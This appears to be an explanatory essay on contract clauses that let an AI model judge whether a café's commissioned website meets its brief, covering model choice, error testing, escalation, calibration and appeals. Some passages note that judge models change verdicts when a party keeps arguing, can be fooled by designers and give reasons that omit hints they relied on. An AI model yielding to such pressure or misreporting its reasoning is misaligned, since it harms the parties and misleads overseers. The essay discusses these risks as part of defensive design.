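Arbel and Hoffman, who ran the hidden-clause experiment, propose that contracts include a "Choice of Model" clause. Many contracts already specify how they should be read. Derivatives contracts use an industry body's definitions, for example, and some agreements name a dictionary for settling disputed words. Arbel and Hoffman's sample clause sends disputes over "an omitted or ambiguous term" first to a named model and version "or any successor", under a protocol that the parties specify.

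That wording covers only what a contract means. The café also wants the model to inspect a website, so its clause needs more detail.

| Item | The café's draft |
|---|---|
| Model | One exact version, and not just the maker's name |
| Instructions | The full text, including anything the platform adds behind the scenes |
| Tools | A browser to try the site on a phone and a laptop; no web search, no memory of earlier chats |
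| Settings | The reasoning level, and five runs with the majority deciding |
| Material | The contract, the brief, the final site and one reply from each side |
| Fallback | A second named model that has passed the same test, or else a person |

Drafters can easily overlook the model's tools. A web search may turn up details about the parties or their dispute, and memory from earlier chats may already include the owner's side of the story.

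Arbel and Hoffman would require anyone who relies on a model's answer in court to disclose the model, version, prompt, system instructions, settings and tools. The other side could then repeat the query or run a competing one. They also want severe penalties for fabricated outputs. But they assume a human judge will treat the answer as evidence and give reasons for the decision. An escrow program doesn't weigh evidence, so the café and the designer need the same disclosures before any money moves.

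The model may become unavailable before the designer finishes. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names a model without a version should cover later versions, as contracts that refer to an industry's rules often cover revisions to them. Parties who want to fix the version would have to say so. Arbel and Hoffman acknowledge that, according to a leading drafting manual, a reference without a version means the one in force at signing. The café should therefore state its choice either way. Fixing the version makes sense for an eight-week job. For a five-year supply contract, the parties could let a new version take over only after it passes the test the old one passed.

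If the parties name a panel, they have to say how to combine its votes. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority of their six models, the panel gave no answer on eight of the 119 contracts. They suggest treating a split as a reason for closer human scrutiny. Unanimity deserves a lot of weight but shouldn't be conclusive, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. Unanimity probably deserves less weight on matters of taste. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), models that agree with one another on factual questions also agree with people, but on questions that depend on someone's situation they overlook things that people care about.

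### A drafter who picks a friendly model

The most serious objection to these clauses is that whoever drafts the contract can pick a model that favours them. Suppose a freelance platform tries ten models on 200 old disputes. Two of them each make 16 mistakes, but one makes 14 of these in favour of buyers and the other makes 14 in favour of sellers. The platform can truthfully advertise either as 92% accurate, but the seller-friendly model approves 24 more sites than the buyer-friendly one. At $8,000 a site, that is a difference of $192,000, and a platform that depends on buyers for its income would prefer the buyer-friendly model.

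The parties could deal with this by publishing each model's errors in each direction and letting the side that didn't draft the contract choose the judge from a short list. They could also draw one model from the list at random after delivery. That would make it harder to build the site for one particular judge, but an honest designer would also learn less from trial verdicts on drafts.

Arbel and Hoffman expect well-advised parties to run the contract through the chosen model before they sign. If both sides see how the model would fill a gap and leave it unfilled, they have arguably accepted the model's answer. But one side may dislike the answer and keep quiet because raising it would end the deal. Arbel and Hoffman think courts would need to tell these cases apart, perhaps by looking at the drafting history, and they leave open what should follow. They also ask who will have access to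 the models and at what price. A new freelancer on a platform will probably not test any gaps, even though the platform can test thousands.

### Proving what the parties agreed

The café and the designer must also be able to prove which instructions they accepted. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* (June 2026) presents an open standard for doing this when AI agents buy things. Software records a digital fingerprint of the terms with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms and can later show that it matches the fingerprint. The parties can also choose the governing law and how to resolve disputes.

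Most of this is optional. The Legal Context Protocol's core specification, *The Standard*, requires only the web address of a downloadable file of terms. The protocol's advisory part, *Level 4*, describes links to dispute services, escrow, returns and claims. It recommends escrow for high-value commitments, and automatic checks around the time of payment for small, frequent purchases that aren't worth a dispute.

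The published dispute fields include a method, a jurisdiction and a contact, but no model. The café could put the whole table above in the terms file, and the fingerprint would cover it. The association says the protocol doesn't make an agreement enforceable, and the American Arbitration Association's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that it doesn't solve model mistakes. The protocol could prove that the designer had agreed to "calm colours", but somebody would still have to decide whether mustard meets that term.

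### Turning "aesthetically pleasing" into questions

A single verdict on whether a work is "aesthetically pleasing" is hard to dispute because it combines several judgments. *SESSE* (2026) points out that when two judges disagree about overall quality, or one judge gives different verdicts on the same work, nobody can tell where the disagreement lies. Asking separate questions can show where it is.

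Researchers have already split up visual quality in several ways. *Can Vision Language Models Assess Graphic Design Aesthetics?* (2026) divides it into graphics, colour, layout and font, with narrower questions under each, such as whether the text is legible. *FigmaEval* (2026) uses 22 criteria for professional interface designs, and the model has to support each score by pointing to a particular screen or region. The café could manage with six questions:

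1. Can a customer read every page on a phone without zooming in?
2. Do the headings, buttons and spacing follow one pattern across the five pages?
3. Are the photographs sharp and undistorted?
4. Do the colours suit the mood that the brief describes?
5. Does every page look finished?
6. Taking the site as a whole, would a reasonable owner of a café like this one be content to show it to customers?

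The fourth question makes the verdict on the mustard pages depend on what the brief asks for.

Specific questions can help a model judge a great deal. In *WebVR*, model judges agreed with design experts 59–67% of the time without a list of visual criteria and 77–87% of the time with one. But those lists were written for each page, so a generic list from the internet might help the café much less.

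Splitting a judgment into parts doesn't always make it more accurate. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) compared item-by-item checks with a single overall verdict on whether reference material supported an answer. On one set of questions, the overall verdict was 1.75 to 7 percentage points more accurate. On another, checking item by item did at least as well for every model.

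The bigger loss is that a list of answers doesn't show how much each answer matters. In an example from *JudgeProfile* (2026), seven people compared two chatbot replies. All seven said the first was more carefully qualified and the second more direct, but two preferred the first and five preferred the second. Everybody might likewise agree that the café's site is original and slightly hard to read, but disagree on whether it is good. A rule such as "four of the first five" doesn't avoid this problem, because under it a blurred photograph counts as much as an unreadable menu.

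Under a checklist, a designer can also lose marks for a good idea that the drafter didn't expect. To guard against this, the grading instructions in *DesignTaste* (2026) tell the model that the brief is context, not a list of compulsory features, and that restrained or indirect designs can earn high scores. A home page with one photograph and a booking button might be the best page for a café, but it would score badly on a checklist that gave marks for each feature.

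The sixth question keeps some of the original standard. If the model answers yes to the first five questions and no to the sixth, or the other way round, the contract could require a person to judge the site. The designer would still know most of what the café wants, and a site that satisfies the list but looks awful wouldn't pass automatically.

### Testing the judge on 200 past websites

A platform can test its judge on past deliveries, which a café with only one site can't do. Suppose people have already judged 200 of the platform's delivered sites using the same six questions. The platform runs the model on those sites exactly as the clause describes, and the model's verdict differs from the people's on 16 of them, an error rate of 8%.

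Another 200 sites would give a somewhat different figure. The usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.08 × 0.92 / 200) ≈ 0.038

or about 3.8 percentage points, so the true rate plausibly lies between 4.2% and 11.8%. Halving the margin would take 800 sites.

The error rates in each direction are even less certain. Suppose people accepted 160 of the sites and rejected 40, and the model rejected 6 of the 160 and approved 10 of the 40. It missed 25% of the bad sites, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points because there were only 40. The platform should find more bad sites to test the model on before it promises cafés much protection.

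This calculation treats the people's verdicts as correct, but they may not be. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, had a person recheck answers that two models had apparently misjudged on a widely used factual test. In 24 of the 26 cases where both models were marked wrong, the evidence didn't support the official answer. The platform should have at least two people judge each site separately, and then recheck the 16 disagreements.

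It should also write the instructions before looking at these 200 sites. If it tries 30 versions of the prompt and reports the best score, part of that score is luck.

Even a well-run test of this kind doesn't measure how the model performs when designers try to fool it, because the designers of those 200 sites had no reason to. Suppose one trick produces a wrong verdict 60% of the time and a tenth of future designers use it. The error rate then rises from 8% to 13.2% (0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 60%), although the model hasn't changed and the old test would still show 8%.

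The platform therefore needs a separate test in which it pays people to get bad sites approved and good ones rejected, with its planned defences against manipulation switched on. It should report this result separately from the 8%, because averaging the two would hide it. The test can reveal a weakness but can't prove that none remains, since a designer with $8,000 at stake may try harder than a tester on an hourly rate. The test should also include ordinary pressure, such as a party who keeps arguing. *Jagged Judges* (2026) stress-tested nine frontier models on 14 judging tasks, and all nine changed their verdicts at substantial rates.

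### When to send a case to a person

Suppose either kind of wrong verdict costs $8,000 and a human review costs $400. Let *p* be the chance that the model is wrong about a particular site. Relying on the model costs 8,000*p* on average, so a human review is cheaper when

8,000*p* > 400, or *p* > 0.05

The program should send the site to a person whenever the model's chance of error exceeds 5%, or equivalently, its confidence is below 95%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove the general rule in *Act or Escalate?*, which is to escalate when confidence is below 1 − (cost of review ÷ cost of an error).

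The rule is correct only if the human reviewer is always right. If the reviewer errs 2% of the time, the review effectively costs $560 ($400 plus 2% of $8,000), and the cut-off rises to 7%. If the parties put the cost of a wrong verdict at only $2,000, because one side gains what the other loses, even a perfect reviewer is worth calling only when the model's chance of error exceeds 20%.

With an average error rate of 8%, relying on the model for every site would cost $640 a site, more than the $400 for reviewing them all. But the margin on the test runs from 4.2% to 11.8%, so 200 sites can't even settle which is cheaper. The model becomes much more useful if its confidence separates the easy sites from the hard ones. Suppose the 16 errors fell like this:

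| Model's confidence | Sites | Errors | Average cost of relying on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 150 | 3 (2%) | $160 |
| Below 95% | 50 | 13 (26%) | $2,080 |

Accepting the first group and sending the second to a person costs $220 a site on average, about a third of the cost of relying on the model alone. But three errors in 150 is a small number to depend on, and the true error rate in that group could be nearly 6%, which is above the cut-off.

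### Does 95% confident mean right 95% of the time?

The rule works only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the example that about 80% of the cases to which a calibrated judge assigns a probability of 0.8 should turn out to be correct.

If the café's model claims 97% confidence but is right only 88% of the time, the program accepts its verdict in the belief that the expected loss is $240. The real expected loss is $960, and the program should have paid for a review. (Gensyn's voting threshold depends on calibration in the same way if it varies with the model's confidence.)

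Besides being calibrated, the model's confidence has to be higher when the model is right than when it is wrong. A model that is right 92% of the time and reports 92% confidence for every site is perfectly calibrated, but the program would send every site to a person.

In 2025, model judges were often badly overconfident. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) asked 14 models to pick the correct one of two answers to hard questions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 39 percentage points for GPT-4o, 26 for GPT-4.1 and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4.

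Newer models look better in some tests. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models judge whether a text was faithful to its source. With ordinary instructions, the gap was 9 to 13 points for five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell to between 3 and 11 points when the instructions warned the model that it had been "consistently overconfident" and made it argue both sides first. The warning accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

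But GPT-4o's gap on Hsiao's test was only 8 points, against 39 on the harder questions. Calibration therefore depends heavily on the task, and a platform can't assume that a figure from one kind of work applies to another kind. Averages can hide these differences. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred models' estimates of their own accuracy from how readily they passed decisions to a person. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80% and its accuracy 78%, but the estimate was 38 points too low in one set of loan decisions and 27 points too high in one set of content moderation decisions.

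Li and colleagues tested models up to GPT-6 Astra and found their confidence useful on questions with a clear right answer. When GPT-6 Astra was at least 90% confident, it was wrong only 3.5% of the time on one collection of answer pairs and 2.0% on a harder one. The most worrying result for the café comes from another test, in which three other models judged whether a chatbot's reply contained invented material, with no source to check it against. They were right 54–56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, but their average confidence was 91–96%. GPT-5.4 averaged 96%, so a program with the café's cut-off would have accepted many verdicts that were little better than guesses.

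None of these tests covers web design, and there is no source against which to check whether a site is "aesthetically pleasing". The platform should therefore assume that the model's confidence about taste is unreliable until its own test shows otherwise. The 95% rule may work for the booking form but not for the colours. If so, a person should judge the colours every time.

A fairly small test on local cases can help. Afrin and Shihab tried to correct judges' confidence, mostly with small models. A correction learned on one task did harm in 34% of attempts on another, while a simpler correction based on 16 cases from the new task did harm in 9%. Li and colleagues used about 100 local cases to choose a cut-off for passing work from a cheap judge to GPT-6 Astra. If they picked a cut-off that looked good enough on average, the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy was about 45%. If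 the cut-off also had to look good enough on a pessimistic estimate, the risk fell to about 5%.

The program should apply the cut-off itself instead of asking the model whether it needs help, because a program can compare two numbers without error. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiments, some models made the decision themselves even when they were barely better than chance, and others handed over nearly every decision. Telling GPT-5-mini how heavily mistakes would count and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct choices from 65% to 87%, but it still made errors.

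### Reasons, appeals and getting the money back

The contract should require a reason for each of the six answers, with the page or test that supports it. The designer can then check a claim such as "The booking form failed on a phone at 3:10 p.m." The stated reason may not be what produced the verdict. Arbel and Hoffman cite a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models usually mentioned the hints they had relied on less than 20% of the time. But a false claim about the booking form would still give the designer grounds for appeal.

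Before any appeal, the designer should have time, say seven days, to fix small faults. Either side could then ask for a human review within five working days, which is long enough for somebody who was asleep or on holiday when the verdict arrived. The reviewer should inspect the site before reading the model's reasons and should be free to award part of the fee, such as $7,900 for a good site with the wrong logo. The loser could pay the $400 cost of the review, so that neither side appeals just to cause delay.

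A further appeal could go to arbitration. The American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes* offers a standard clause that covers any claim arising from the contract. Arbitrating every claim may cost too much with only $8,000 at stake, so the parties might limit arbitration to fraud, gross mistakes and departures from the agreed procedure. Whether a court would enforce each part of this arrangement depends on how it classifies the verdict.

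These rights are of little use if the program pays within minutes, so the money should stay in escrow until the appeal period ends. At 10% annual interest, holding $8,000 for another week costs about $15, though the delay may be a greater hardship for a designer with rent due. The program could also hold back $800 for a month in case the café discovers that the designer faked a test.

Once the designer has withdrawn the rest, the program can't retrieve it. The contract should therefore include a promise to repay money obtained through a verdict that a reviewer or court later overturns, along with the designer's legal name and address, since the café can't sue a blockchain address. While the money is still in escrow, the program could let any two of the café, the designer and the reviewer redirect it. The café and the designer could then settle without the reviewer, and the reviewer could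 correct a wrong verdict if the side it harmed agreed, but couldn't take the money alone. If the model goes offline or the reviewer falls ill, a named replacement should take over after 30 days, or the $8,000 could stay locked indefinitely.
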